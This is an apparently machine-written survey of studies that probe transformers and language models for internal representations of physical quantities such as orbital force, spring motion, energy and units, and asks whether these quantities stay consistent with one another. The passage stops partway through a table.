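Even a model trained only on map data may not arrange locations by distance. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examines a transformer trained on random walks through the streets of Manhattan. From its activations, 99.6% of the intersections could be identified with at least 90% accuracy, as could the legal moves from each one. The model grouped intersections mainly by which moves were legal there. Intersections close together on the map also had somewhat similar representations, but this relationship was weaker.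 Whether a street is one-way matters more for predicting the next turn than how far it is from other places.

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) reports a similar effect of the training task. Transformers trained only to give distances formed thread-like representations, those trained on angles formed surfaces, and those trained on compass directions formed separate clusters. Linear probes could still recover coordinates from most of these representations, so a successful coordinate probe does not show that a model handles distances and directions in the same way. Training one model on several tasks made the representations more alike. Ordinary text mixes distances, routes and directions, which may lead language models to form a shared map, at least for places that people write about in all three ways.

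## Do transformers trained on motion represent position, speed and force consistently?

Some of the most detailed evidence on linked quantities comes from small transformers trained to predict the next position of a simulated moving body, such as a planet or a weight on a spring. Because researchers wrote the simulations, they know every true position, speed, mass and force. If two of a model's internal estimates disagree, they can tell which one is wrong. These transformers were not trained on text, so the results may not carry over to language models.

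Position, speed and force are also strictly linked, because force determines how quickly a body's velocity changes, and the law of gravity ties the force on a planet to its distance from the star.

### A weight on a spring

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, studied transformers that predict the motion of a weight bouncing on a spring without friction. The transformers receive the weight's position x and velocity v at a series of evenly spaced moments and predict both for the next moment. Each of the 5,000 series has its own frequency ω and time step Δt. The model receives neither number, so it has to infer what it needs from the positions and velocities.

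Different methods can give the same prediction, so it is hard to find out how a model does this. Kantamneni and colleagues began with an easier task, in which the model receives pairs of numbers linked by y = wx and predicts the next y. If x = 2 goes with y = 6, the model can predict y for x = 4 by working out that w is 3 and multiplying, or by doubling the 6 because 4 is twice 2. Both methods give 12, but only the first needs w. Linear probes often failed to find w in the smaller networks, even though w defines the task.

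For the spring, they considered three methods. The exact one multiplies the current position and velocity by four numbers:

x′ = cos(ωΔt) x + (sin(ωΔt)/ω) v

v′ = −ω sin(ωΔt) x + cos(ωΔt) v

With ω = 2 radians per second and a time step of half a second, this gives x′ = 0.54x + 0.42v and v′ = −1.68x + 0.54v. The four multipliers form a matrix called the matrix exponential, e^(AΔt), where A is the matrix that turns x and v into their rates of change.

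The other two methods are approximations. A Taylor expansion adds up powers of AΔt and stops after a few terms. A linear multistep method combines the rates of change from several earlier moments and needs only AΔt itself. Both work well for short time steps and badly for long ones. For example, a weight released 1 cm from its rest point is back where it started after one full bounce, but a Taylor expansion that stops at the third power would put it almost 19 cm from the rest point on the other side. The training data included time steps of up to a full bounce, so there was some reason to expect the transformers to use the exact method.

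Each method requires the network to compute a different intermediate quantity between its input and its output. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for all three quantities in 25 transformers with one to five layers and activations of 2 to 32 numbers. The R² and share of variance in this table are the highest they found.

| Measure | Linear multistep, AΔt | Taylor expansion, (AΔt)³ | Matrix exponential, e^(AΔt) |
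|---|---|---|---|
| R² of linear probes for the quantity | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between probe quality and the model's accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Share of the activations' variance that the quantity explains | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of models that beat guessing after an intervention | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

The last row is the most convincing. For the intervention, Kantamneni and colleagues fitted a linear map from the intermediate quantity to the activation. They then replaced a model's activation with the map's prediction, which removed everything that the map could not predict from the quantity. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 models still did better than a baseline that always predicts the average. This baseline is easy to beat, but only 11 models beat it with each of the other two quantities, and the errors were about ten times larger.

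They also changed Δt in the matrix before calculating the activation. A model that uses the matrix should then predict where the weight will be after the altered time step. The predictions followed the change most closely with the matrix exponential, even in the model whose activations were most favorable to the other two quantities.

All three quantities depend only on ω and Δt, so a probe for one can partly succeed when the model has stored another. An area probe that picks up population has the same problem, but here the researchers could calculate how large the effect should be. They built artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone and probed them for the other two quantities. The scores were close to those from the real models, so the 0.66 and 0.67 in the table are probably by-products of the matrix exponential.

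The four multipliers also constrain one another. Because cos² + sin² = 1, the product of the two cosines minus the product of the other two multipliers must be 1. In the example, 0.54 × 0.54 + 0.42 × 1.68 is 1, apart from rounding. If a model's internal values gave 1.02 and the model applied them repeatedly, the bounces would grow by about 1% per step and nearly double over 65 steps. Kantamneni and colleagues report how accurately the probes read the matrix, but not whether the values they read satisfy this rule. Values read by linear probes would not satisfy it automatically.

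Friction weakened the evidence considerably. The best R² for the matrix exponential fell to 0.54, barely above the 0.51 for the linear multistep method, and all three quantities together explained less than a quarter of the activations' variance. But transformers trained only on springs that bounce several times before they stop could also predict springs that return to rest without bouncing. The textbook formulas for the two cases look quite different, so these models probably learned something general about the motion. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect the models use a method that is not on their list.

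### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict orbits and tested whether it had learned anything like Newton's law.

Vafa and colleagues trained the 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens), each with up to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token. The bins cover 100 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun, so each is about 2 million km wide.

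The transformer predicted the next position with an R² above 0.9999. Planets don't move far between observations, so even repeating the last position would score about 0.998, judging by the errors that Vafa and colleagues report. The transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that baseline's for the next step and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

Because a linear probe can't show whether a model uses a quantity, Vafa and colleagues instead examined how the model learns something new from a few examples. Many different rules fit any small set of examples, and a learner's tendency to settle on some of them rather than others is its inductive bias. If the model works from the physical state of a system (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities), new rules that it learns should depend on that state too. The test, which they call an inductive bias probe,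 goes as follows:

1. Invent a quantity by adding up the six numbers of the state with random weights, and calculate it for 100 examples.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the transformer on these examples, which means continuing its training so that it predicts the new quantity from the trajectory.
3. Repeat this with new weights until there are 100 fine-tuned copies, and apply them all to the same set of new trajectories.
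4. For each pair of trajectories, measure how much the predictions differ on average.
5. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state, and compare the results.

For trajectories i and j, the difference in step 4 is

d(i, j) = (1/100) Σ (ŷₖ(i) − ŷₖ(j))²

where ŷₖ is the prediction of copy k. Two planets in almost the same state have almost the same value for any of the invented quantities, so d should be small for them and larger for planets in very different states. The transformer did not follow this pattern. It often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

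A poor result on this test doesn't rule out useful knowledge of the state, as Vafa and colleagues' experiments with the board game Othello show. They trained transformers to predict legal moves and applied a version of the test in which the state is the board. One score measures whether the model treats identical boards alike, and the other measures whether it tells different boards apart. A transformer trained on moves and one with no earlier training both scored about 0.70 on the first measure, but the trained one scored lower on the second, at 0.62 compared with 0.84. It was still more accurate when learning a new task, judging which player has more pieces, at 96% compared with 75%. However, across the five types of network in the study, those with better scores tended to learn such tasks better.

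The Othello experiments also suggest that a model may learn which next moves are possible instead of the full state. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to reproduce the board, the reconstructed boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. Training only on next-step prediction does not directly penalize a model for failing to distinguish states that lead to the same next step.

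### Five formulas for one force

Vafa and colleagues then tested gravity directly by fine-tuning the transformer to predict the force on the planets of our solar system. The force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at distance r is proportional to m₁m₂/r². They gave the transformer the true force for 1% of the observations, and it predicted the rest poorly. An oracle that received the true state did well with the same amount of data.

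In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems. They then ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions. The search returned a different formula for each sample, whereas it returned Newton's law all five times when run on the oracle's predictions.

| Sample | Formula for the transformer's predicted force |
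|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the formulas do not contain the distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This goes too far, because all five samples were drawn at random from one model's predictions for one set of test systems. More likely, no short formula fits the predictions well, and the search returned whatever happened to suit each sample. If the masses are in the simulation's units, where no planet exceeds 0.001, the second formula gives 0.54 for every planet. The failure is still real, since the same search worked on the oracle's predictions.

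However, the oracle had an advantage because its input included the planet's mass. The transformer could hardly have inferred the mass, since a light planet follows almost the same path whatever it weighs. To compensate, Vafa and colleagues included two true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, but the transformer would have had to store them and match them to the right system. Another experiment addresses this objection better. They trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body visibly moves the other, so the two paths should reveal both masses. That model also failed, and the search returned m₁/eʳ.

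An appendix reports a simpler version of the force test on three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet in a simulated solar system, with the strength of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the strength at the other 440. The prompt described the planet as orbiting a sun at the origin but didn't label the force values as forces.

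A single given value is enough to solve this task. In Vafa and colleagues' example, the force is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is 27.0 AU from the sun. At the last moment the planet is 25.6 AU away, so by the inverse-square law the force must be about 11% stronger, or 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. Most of the language models' predictions were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover the law from them. But the experiment covered only five solar systems and examined only the models' answers. A model that could apply the law could also have failed because it did not recognise the numbers as forces.

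### A blurred map inside the orbit model

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure inside the trained transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released. They started with the token embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up before its first layer. Each of the 7,000 bins along an axis has its own vector, which starts out random, so the model initially has no information about which bins are neighbours.

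After training, linear probes could estimate a bin's position from its vector with an R² of only about 0.86. The bins are evenly spread over 100 AU, so the typical error is about 11 AU, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. When Liu and colleagues plotted a circular orbit from the probes' estimates, the result was four fuzzy clouds. They argue that a model without a good map of space cannot calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on the square of the distance.

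This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Every bin has a different vector, so the exact position is preserved, and later layers could reconstruct the map. The model's accurate predictions suggest that these layers recover at least part of it.

The number of bins seems to matter. In a simpler simulation of a point moving back and forth, halving the number of bins reduced the unexplained variance (1 − R²) by a factor of about 2.5. Doubling the training data reduced it slightly less. Liu and colleagues therefore built their own orbit models with plain coordinates as input instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better than plain coordinates. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors that build up when a model using plain coordinates predicts many steps in a row. Adding random noise to the positions during training largely solved the problem, and plain coordinates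 then gave more accurate orbits than bins.

### One orbit described in two ways

Liu and colleagues also varied the context, the number of earlier positions that the model can use. Two positions are enough in principle, because Newton's laws determine the next one approximately as

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The acceleration comes from the force of gravity. With 100 positions, a model can instead compute the shape of the ellipse and continue along it. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for both kinds of information. They probed for the force's strength and two components, and for half the ellipse's length, half its width and a vector along its long axis. The table shows the approximate R² for each group.

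| Context | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

At intermediate context lengths, the probes gradually did better on the ellipse and worse on the force as the context grew. The models with longer contexts were more accurate many steps ahead, so better predictions did not go with a better representation of the force.

The two descriptions of an orbit contain the same information. In these simulations, every star has the same mass, and the units make the strength of gravity 1. If a planet is at distance r and moving at speed v, half the length of its ellipse, a, follows from

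1/a = 2/r − v²

For a planet at distance 1 moving at speed 1.1, a is therefore 1/(2 − 1.21), or about 1.27. The force on it is 1/r², which is 1. Conversely, the ellipse and the planet's position on it determine its speed.

A model can still represent one of these descriptions exactly and the other only roughly, because it has to compute only what its predictions require. With a context of 2, the model needs the force but not *a*. A linear probe can still recover *a* fairly well, because *a* depends on the distance and speed, which the model represents. But the relationship is nonlinear, so the probe only approximates it. If the R² of 0.9 holds for *a* on its own, the probe's typical error would be about 0.14, compared with 0.02 for the model with 100 positions.

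If a researcher calculated a from the true position and speed, the result would often differ by 10% or more from the probe's value in the model with a context of 2. This difference would count as a mismatch between internal quantities when measured by a consistency residual, but it would not mean that the model makes contradictory calculations, because the model may never use a. A language model could produce the same result if it stored objects' mass and volume but never calculated density.

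The figures of 0.9 are also hard to interpret because the model with 100 positions receives the current position as input, and the force always points from the planet to the star. A probe could therefore get some of its score from the input alone. The R² of a linear probe on the raw coordinates would show how much the network adds.

Liu and colleagues report the best R² from anywhere in the network and did not intervene on the activations, so they have not shown that the model with a context of 2 uses the force to predict the next position. Their simulations are also easier than the ones they were meant to explain. Every star has the same mass, so the model only has to learn how the force depends on distance, whereas Vafa and colleagues' test also required it to capture the effect of both masses.

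### Does fine-tuning destroy what it tests?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, blame the test instead of the model. Fine-tuning changes the weights of the whole network, so it may overwrite the knowledge the researcher wants to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe on activations from the unchanged model. The table shows the results on 50 test sets that differ from the training data.

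| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged model's activations | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.05 | 82% |

The transformer's activations evidently contain much more readable information about the force than its input does. The result also weakens Liu and colleagues' argument about the blurred map, because the probe worked best in the tenth of the network's 12 blocks, long after the embeddings. But an average error of 25%, about what a 12% mistake in distance would cause, is far from an exact law. The true accuracy is probably slightly lower, since Internò and colleagues chose the tenth block for its performance on the same 50 test sets.

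Internò and colleagues then found that fine-tuning had changed the later blocks most, and that the activations of these blocks no longer resembled the original ones. Among the neurons that changed most, the strongest correlation with a planet's speed or its distance from the star fell by about 0.15, while the strongest correlation with mass stayed the same. That drop seems more like a partial loss of speed and distance than the erasure they describe.

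Their explanation for the loss is less convincing than their measurements. They report that every star in the fine-tuning data has the same mass and argue that such narrow data led the model to discard speed and distance. But when the star's mass is constant, distance matters more for predicting the force. The criticism of narrow data also applies to only some of Vafa and colleagues' work. The test on our solar system involved a single star, but the experiment behind the five formulas used stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses.

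The two teams may also have fine-tuned differently. The learning rate sets how far each training step changes the weights. Internò and colleagues list a rate of 0.001, five times the rate that Vafa and colleagues chose for our solar system after trying several. A higher rate would probably do more damage.

Internò and colleagues also used symbolic regression and say that their probe recovers the inverse-square law. Their best formula is 0.1/r² plus a remainder made of sines, and the part they present as the law includes neither mass. One of the simpler candidates, 1/(1/r + 1.16), describes a force that grows with distance. In a test on the real solar system, the unchanged model's estimates for Venus had a correlation of only about 0.4 with the true force. Its estimates for Uranus rose and fell at the right times but were off by about 70%. The fine-tuned model did worse overall, and its estimates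 for Jupiter had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true force.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested other types of network on simulations of gas in space. In the simulation of an exploding star, the networks predicted the gas poorly, and a linear probe's estimates of its energy were off by 140% on average. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, presumably because the network learned to estimate the energy during fine-tuning.

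One of the gas simulations comes close to directly testing whether linked quantities are consistent. The energy of the gas should be 1.5 times its pressure, and symbolic regression on the probe's estimates gave 1.48 times the pressure. But the pressure was part of the input, so the network only had to preserve it for the probe to succeed.

### What remains in dispute

Vafa and colleagues never tried to read the force from their model's activations, although Liu and colleagues describe the Vafa result as a failure of the model's internal representations. The force can be readable from the activations and still help little when the model learns a new task. The correlations of 0.91 and 0.05 therefore don't contradict each other, and the disagreement is about why fine-tuning fails.

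Researchers could help settle this with a more careful experiment that fine-tunes the same model at several learning rates, on stars of many different masses, and fits a new linear probe for the force after each run. If the probe could still read the force but the model predicted it badly for new systems, damage to the representation could not be the main cause of the bad predictions. If a lower learning rate kept the force readable and led to good predictions, Vafa and colleagues' result would reflect their procedure more than the model.

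It is also unclear whether any of the orbit models use the force. Among these studies, only Kantamneni and colleagues changed an internal quantity and checked whether the predicted motion changed to match. Their interventions worked well only for springs without friction.

None of the studies checked the estimates of position, speed and force for the same planet against one another. With plain coordinates as targets, a researcher could calculate distance from the position estimates, then compare the force it implies with the estimate from a separate force probe. Fitting linear probes would not by itself produce agreement, because force is not a linear function of position. Velocity, however, is a linear function of two positions, so linear probes fitted to the same activations could agree automatically. To avoid this, the researcher would have to estimate the positions from the activations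 at two successive time steps and the velocity from those at a third. Liu and colleagues' models would be a good place to start, because some versions represent the force exactly and others only roughly.

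## Do pretrained language models keep quantities consistent in the physics they read?

A language model trained on ordinary text can also receive physics in its prompt, as a list of measured positions or a word problem. To answer well, it has to work out quantities the prompt leaves out, such as speed or energy. In Vafa and colleagues' force test, three such models often gave wrong answers, but nobody examined their activations. Studies of open models have examined internal representations, and the results are suggestive but easy to overinterpret.

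### Three weights and two springs

Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, simulated three weights moving along a line, with a spring between each pair of neighbours. They prompted Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B to act as a physics simulator and listed all three positions at 32 to 512 equally spaced moments. The model then had to predict the third weight's position at each of the next 32 moments, receiving the true positions of the other two weights at every step. It had no extra training for the task.

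The forecasts improved as the list grew longer. With short lists, the model often predicted only the rough rhythm of the bouncing. Rounding is probably one reason, because it means that a good estimate of speed requires many time points. In the example Song and colleagues print, the third weight moves from 0.987 to 0.985 in the first step. With only three decimals, the true step could be anywhere between 0.001 and 0.003, so a kinetic energy calculated from it could vary by a factor of nine.

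The total energy of the system is the kinetic energy T of the weights plus the potential energy V in the springs:

E = T + V = Σ ½mv² + Σ ½k(stretch)²

where m and v are the mass and speed of a weight, and k is the stiffness of a spring. There is no friction, so T and V change while E stays constant.

To look for these energies, Song and colleagues took the activation at the separator just before each predicted position. They correlated each of its 5,120 numbers with each energy, rather than fitting a probe to the whole activation, and reported the 30 strongest correlations per layer, ignoring their sign. They did this for 20 series that the model forecast well and 20 on which it failed, usually by predicting an almost constant position.

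The correlations with kinetic and potential energy were weak in the early layers, peaked in the middle ones and then levelled off or declined. They grew gradually with the length of the list and were stronger in good forecasts than in failed ones. Song and colleagues focused mainly on the Lagrangian, kinetic minus potential energy, which physicists use to derive equations of motion. Its peak correlation increased with model size in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Two other model families, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3, had different patterns across their layers, so the peak in the middle layers may be specific to Qwen3.

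Song and colleagues also estimated how much each number in the activation contributes to the forecast, by multiplying the number by the rate at which the log-probability of the predicted digits changes with it. In the middle layers, during good forecasts, numbers that followed the energies more closely tended to contribute more. They found almost no such tendency in failed forecasts, or for the third weight's position and speed. They conclude that the model uses the energy-related numbers, while the position and speed signals mostly reflect the input. This is plausible, but the calculation only concerns tiny changes to the activations, and they did not alter the energy signal to see whether the forecast would change.

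### What a correlation with energy leaves open

Because T + V is constant within a series, V equals a constant minus T, and the Lagrangian equals 2T minus the same constant. A number that correlates with one of these three quantities over a single series must therefore correlate equally strongly with the other two, so the similar results for the three are not fully independent.

The prompt doesn't determine the total energy. Doubling every mass and every spring's stiffness would double the energy without changing the motion, and Song and colleagues drew new masses and springs for each series. They also rescaled each weight's positions separately, which hides how far it moves. Even someone who knew the physics perfectly could only guess the total energy from the listed positions, perhaps from how fast the weights bounce.

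Chance could also explain much of the correlation with total energy. The energy never changes within a series, so 20 series give only 20 different values. If each of the 5,120 numbers in the activation were random but constant within a series, the 30 best would all correlate with the energy at roughly 0.6 or more. Real activations are not like that, so the chance level is probably lower. Song and colleagues found much weaker correlations with random values than with the energy. But if they drew a new random value at every moment, their baseline had 640 different values instead of 20, which would make chance correlations look far too small. One random value per series would be a fairer comparison.

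The evidence for kinetic energy is better because kinetic energy varies within a series. But a signal that only reflects how much the latest positions in the list are changing would also rise and fall with kinetic energy, even if the model didn't represent energy itself.

Even if a model's activations do encode energy, the encoded position, speed and energy may not be consistent with each other. Suppose one number in the activations has a correlation of 0.8 with kinetic energy and another has a correlation of 0.8 with speed. Each leaves 36% of the variance unexplained, so the energy signal could be too low when the speed signal is too high. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so it can't test whether kinetic energy quadruples when speed doubles.

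A consistency check would need probes that give actual values. A researcher could use the same masses, springs and scaling in every series, so that the positions determine the energies, and fit separate probes for the speeds and the kinetic energy. Unlike ridge estimates of T, V and E, these estimates would not agree automatically, because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed.

### Position and speed in a sentence

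People usually describe motion in words rather than in columns of positions. Tehenan and colleagues probed descriptions of where objects are, but their sentences don't describe motion. *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026) uses linear probes to look for the direction of motion at several stages of models that take video as input. Direction is only part of velocity, and a model that receives video may represent direction differently from one that reads about it.

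A simple test could use a text about a cyclist who passes the 12 km marker at two o'clock and the 27 km marker at three, so her average speed is 15 km/h. A researcher could read each position from the model's internal representations at the end of its clause, and the speed at the end of a later question about it. Replacing 27 with 42 should double the estimated speed and leave the first position unchanged.

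The test would also need a version that changes a number unrelated to the ride, such as the price of the cyclist's lunch. If the probe's speed estimate rose with that price, the probe would be tracking numbers in the text rather than the cyclist's motion.

### One power in four units

Irrelevant numbers affect how models handle physics problems. For *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) wrote 155 families of problems, each with four versions that have the same correct answer. In one family, the task is to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s. The versions differ only in the laboratory's floor area, which is 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 36 joules every time, but the probability it assigned to that answer was almost three times as high when the floor area was 10 m² as when it was 80 m².

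Fifteen of the families instead express one quantity in different units. For example, a meter reads 200 W, 0.2 kW, 200 J/s or 200,000 mW, and the question asks for the power in watts. The four readings are equal by definition, so these families come closest to testing linked quantities.

Mishra and colleagues score a family by the largest drop in the log-probability of the correct answer, compared with the first version:

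S = max [log p(answer | first version) − log p(answer | other version)]

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. A model that ignored the irrelevant detail, or converted the units perfectly, would score 0. A family counts as sensitive if the drop is at least 0.5 nats, so that the probability falls by a factor of at least 1.65. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on the 140 families in the main test.

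| What differs between the versions | Families | Sensitive | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant quantity, such as floor area | 35 | 34% | 0.5 nats |
| An irrelevant quantity in the same unit as the answer | 100 | 53% | 1.3 nats |
| The unit of the relevant quantity | 5 | 100% | 9.0 nats |

Overall, half of the families were sensitive for Qwen, compared with 23% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 27% for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. Only 25 families were sensitive for both Qwen and Llama, so sensitivity depends on the model as well as the text.

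Some of the largest drops occurred when the irrelevant number nearly matched the answer. In one problem the correct force is 18 newtons, and Qwen's probability for that answer fell by a factor of ten when the prompt gave the temperature of a nearby wall as 18 °C. Mishra and colleagues take this as evidence that Qwen responds to the numeral instead of the physical quantity. Takagi and colleagues saw a similar effect when a list of other places' areas shifted a model's answer. But near matches explain only some cases. Across the 100 families with an irrelevant quantity in the answer's unit, the correlation between closeness to the answer and the size of the drop is only 0.07.

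An important weakness of the score is that it can register a large change in the probability of an answer that the model would almost never give. In one torque problem, the correct answer is 6.928 N·m, and the four versions give another machine's irrelevant torque as 3.5, 6.9, 10 or 14 N·m. When the other torque was 6.9 N·m, the probability Qwen assigned to the correct answer fell by a factor of about 20,000, but it had been only about 2 in 10²⁰ to begin with, and Qwen's own answers were wrong in all four versions. The probability may have been so low partly because the scored answer was written "6.928 N*m", while Qwen writes the unit as "N.m". Llama answered 8 N·m every time, apparently because it left out the angle of the force, yet this family of versions counts as sensitive for Llama too.

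The same caution applies to the power reading. Qwen's largest drop was 13.6 nats, for 0.2 kW, so its probability for the expected answer in that version was at most about one in a million. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to competition between the value in watts and the one in the prompt. The model may have failed to convert kilowatts, or it may tend to repeat the prompt's wording. The main test had only five such families, so the 100% in the table is not a reliable estimate of how often this happens.

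### What the layer-18 probe predicts

Mishra and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict from Qwen's activations whether a family would be sensitive. They took the activation at the last token of the prompt and averaged it over the four versions. The probe did best at layer 18 of 28, with an AUROC of 0.760. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen sensitive family higher than a randomly chosen stable one, and guessing gives 0.5.

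The probe does not estimate any physical quantity, and it could score well just by detecting difficult problems. A second probe, trained to predict whether Qwen's answer is correct, predicted sensitivity equally well (0.766). Removing the part of the sensitivity score that this second probe explains lowered the result only to 0.738, so difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A simple measure of Qwen's uncertainty about its next token reached 0.727, and the 135 families in this comparison are too few to tell whether the activations predict sensitivity better.

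It is also unclear how well the probe would work on unfamiliar problems. About 71% of the families use a template similar to that of another family in the data. When the researchers held out a whole field of physics, the probe scored 0.750, but it averaged 0.734 with shuffled labels, which should give about 0.5. This control is therefore hard to interpret, and Mishra and colleagues do not claim that the probe works in new fields.

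Another of their experiments suggests that irrelevant numbers and changes of unit affect Qwen in different ways. An attention block has several heads, each of which separately brings in information from earlier tokens. Switching off four heads in layer 16 removed the drop, and often reversed it, in 20 families where an irrelevant number in the answer's unit had a strong effect. It did little in four of the five families with changed units. The reasoning model also responded differently to the two changes. Among the families where Qwen was sensitive, the reasoning model was stable on 36 of the 53 with an irrelevant number in the answer's unit, but on none of the five with changed units.

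None of this shows whether Qwen represents 200 W and 0.2 kW as the same power. To test that, a researcher would need to apply a probe for power itself to all four versions. The probe's estimates could agree even while the probability of the written answer falls by a factor of a million.

### Accurate internal comparisons, contradictory answers

Yuchi and colleagues provide the best evidence that answers and activations can differ in this way. For their questions about pairs of numerals, one in scientific notation, they trained linear probes to decide which numeral is larger and compared the probes with the models' own answers. The table also shows how accurate the answers were after fine-tuning on the same kind of question.

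| Model | Probe | Stated answer | Stated answer after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98% | 51% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 50% | 96% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 94% | 53% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 55% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 96% | 58% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97% | 64% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 70% | 96% |

The prompt contained one solved example, and Llama 2 always chose the number in the same position as the correct answer in that example. Swapping 5.7 × 10² and 580 in a question would therefore produce contradictory answers. Yet a linear probe on the model's activations could order 98% of the pairs correctly, so inconsistent answers do not prove that the underlying estimates are inconsistent.

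The comparison favours the probes, which were trained on 8,000 labelled pairs, while the models were given one example. Adding examples to the prompt improved the models' answers, and fine-tuning closed most of the gap. Some of the original errors probably came from confusion about the task, since the models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation.

The probe's accuracy doesn't prove that the model itself compares the numbers, either, because a linear probe can subtract one logarithm from the other if the last activation contains both. But Yuchi and colleagues found that adding the probe's errors to the fine-tuning objective raised the average accuracy of the stated answers from 91.6% to 94.8%. This suggests that better internal comparisons help, although Llama 3.1 got slightly worse and the extra objective could change much else in the network.

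An apparent inconsistency can come from the probe rather than the model. In Mistral-7B, a probe trained on both ordinary and scientific notation (570 and 5.7 × 10²) recovered the logarithms of the numbers with an R² above 0.998. When Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe on one notation and tested it on the other, R² fell to 0.56 or 0.34, depending on which notation it was trained on. A researcher who used only the single-notation probes could easily conclude that the model represents the same number as different sizes in the two notations.

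### Correct answers with impossible physics

Models can also answer correctly while describing the physics incorrectly. In *World Models in Words*, Bourigault (2026) asked seven models that accept images to describe a scene's initial state, what changes and the resulting state, and then answer a question about the scene. A program checked whether each description was possible, for example whether an object accelerates in the direction of the net force. The share of correct answers whose descriptions failed the check ranged from 18% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 42% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

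The program makes mistakes, partly because it judges direction from words such as "rightward" and "decreases". Bourigault reports that human reviewers confirmed 84% of the errors it flagged, so the true rates may differ somewhat, but the problem is clearly common. She does not claim that the descriptions reveal how the models reach their answers. A model could compute the motion correctly but describe it badly.

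Models can also give wrong answers that are physically consistent. Kurban, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Physics as the label for measuring and correcting materials reasoning*, tested four models on scientific data about materials. On average, 22% of answers were either correct but physically inconsistent or wrong but consistent. One task was to read a peak from an X-ray diffraction pattern, where a crystal's structure determines the angles at which peaks can occur. Many of the models' readings were wrong but still passed the consistency check, partly because a reading counted as consistent if it was within 0.5° of a possible peak but had to be within 0.1° of the right answer to count as correct.

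Kurban and colleagues then told the models when a reading broke the physical constraint and let them revise it up to twice. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of consistent readings rose from 37% to 64% across diffraction patterns and another kind of spectrum. But across all four models, only 30% of diffraction readings and 10% of readings from the other spectra were correct after the revisions. Most of the improvement in consistency came from models switching to a different wrong value that passed the check.

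## When one quantity is changed inside the model, do the linked ones follow?

Researchers can also keep the prompt fixed and change a quantity inside the model. If the model computes an object's weight from its size, increasing the internal value for size should also increase the one for weight. If it stores the two separately, the weight should stay the same. A probe can't distinguish these cases, because it may read both quantities equally well in either one.

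*Representation Without Control* (2026) found a direction in the activations of Gemma, Google's open model, that represents whether an earlier gain or loss in the prompt was final or existed only on paper. A linear probe could read this signal even from prompts unlike those used to find it, but shifting the activations along the direction did not reliably change how much risk the model chose to take.

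### What should happen when length doubles

A common intervention adds a multiple of a direction to an activation partway through a run:

a′ = a + αu

Here a is the activation, u is the direction for one quantity, and α sets the size of the edit. The model finishes its calculation from the altered activation, and the researcher records its answer or reads other quantities from later layers.

Suppose an edit doubles the internal length of a bowling ball from 22 to 44 cm. If the ball keeps its shape and density, its width and height double too, so its volume and weight should be eight times as large. The weight should rise from 7 to 56 kg. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the length increases by 0.3 and the weight by 0.9. For any fixed shape, the rule is

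change in log weight = 3 × change in log length + change in log density

The density term is necessary because the density can change after the edit. The table shows four possible responses. In each one, the length is now 44 cm, which implies a volume of about 45 litres.

| Response | Density | Weight | Density × volume |
|---|---|---|---|
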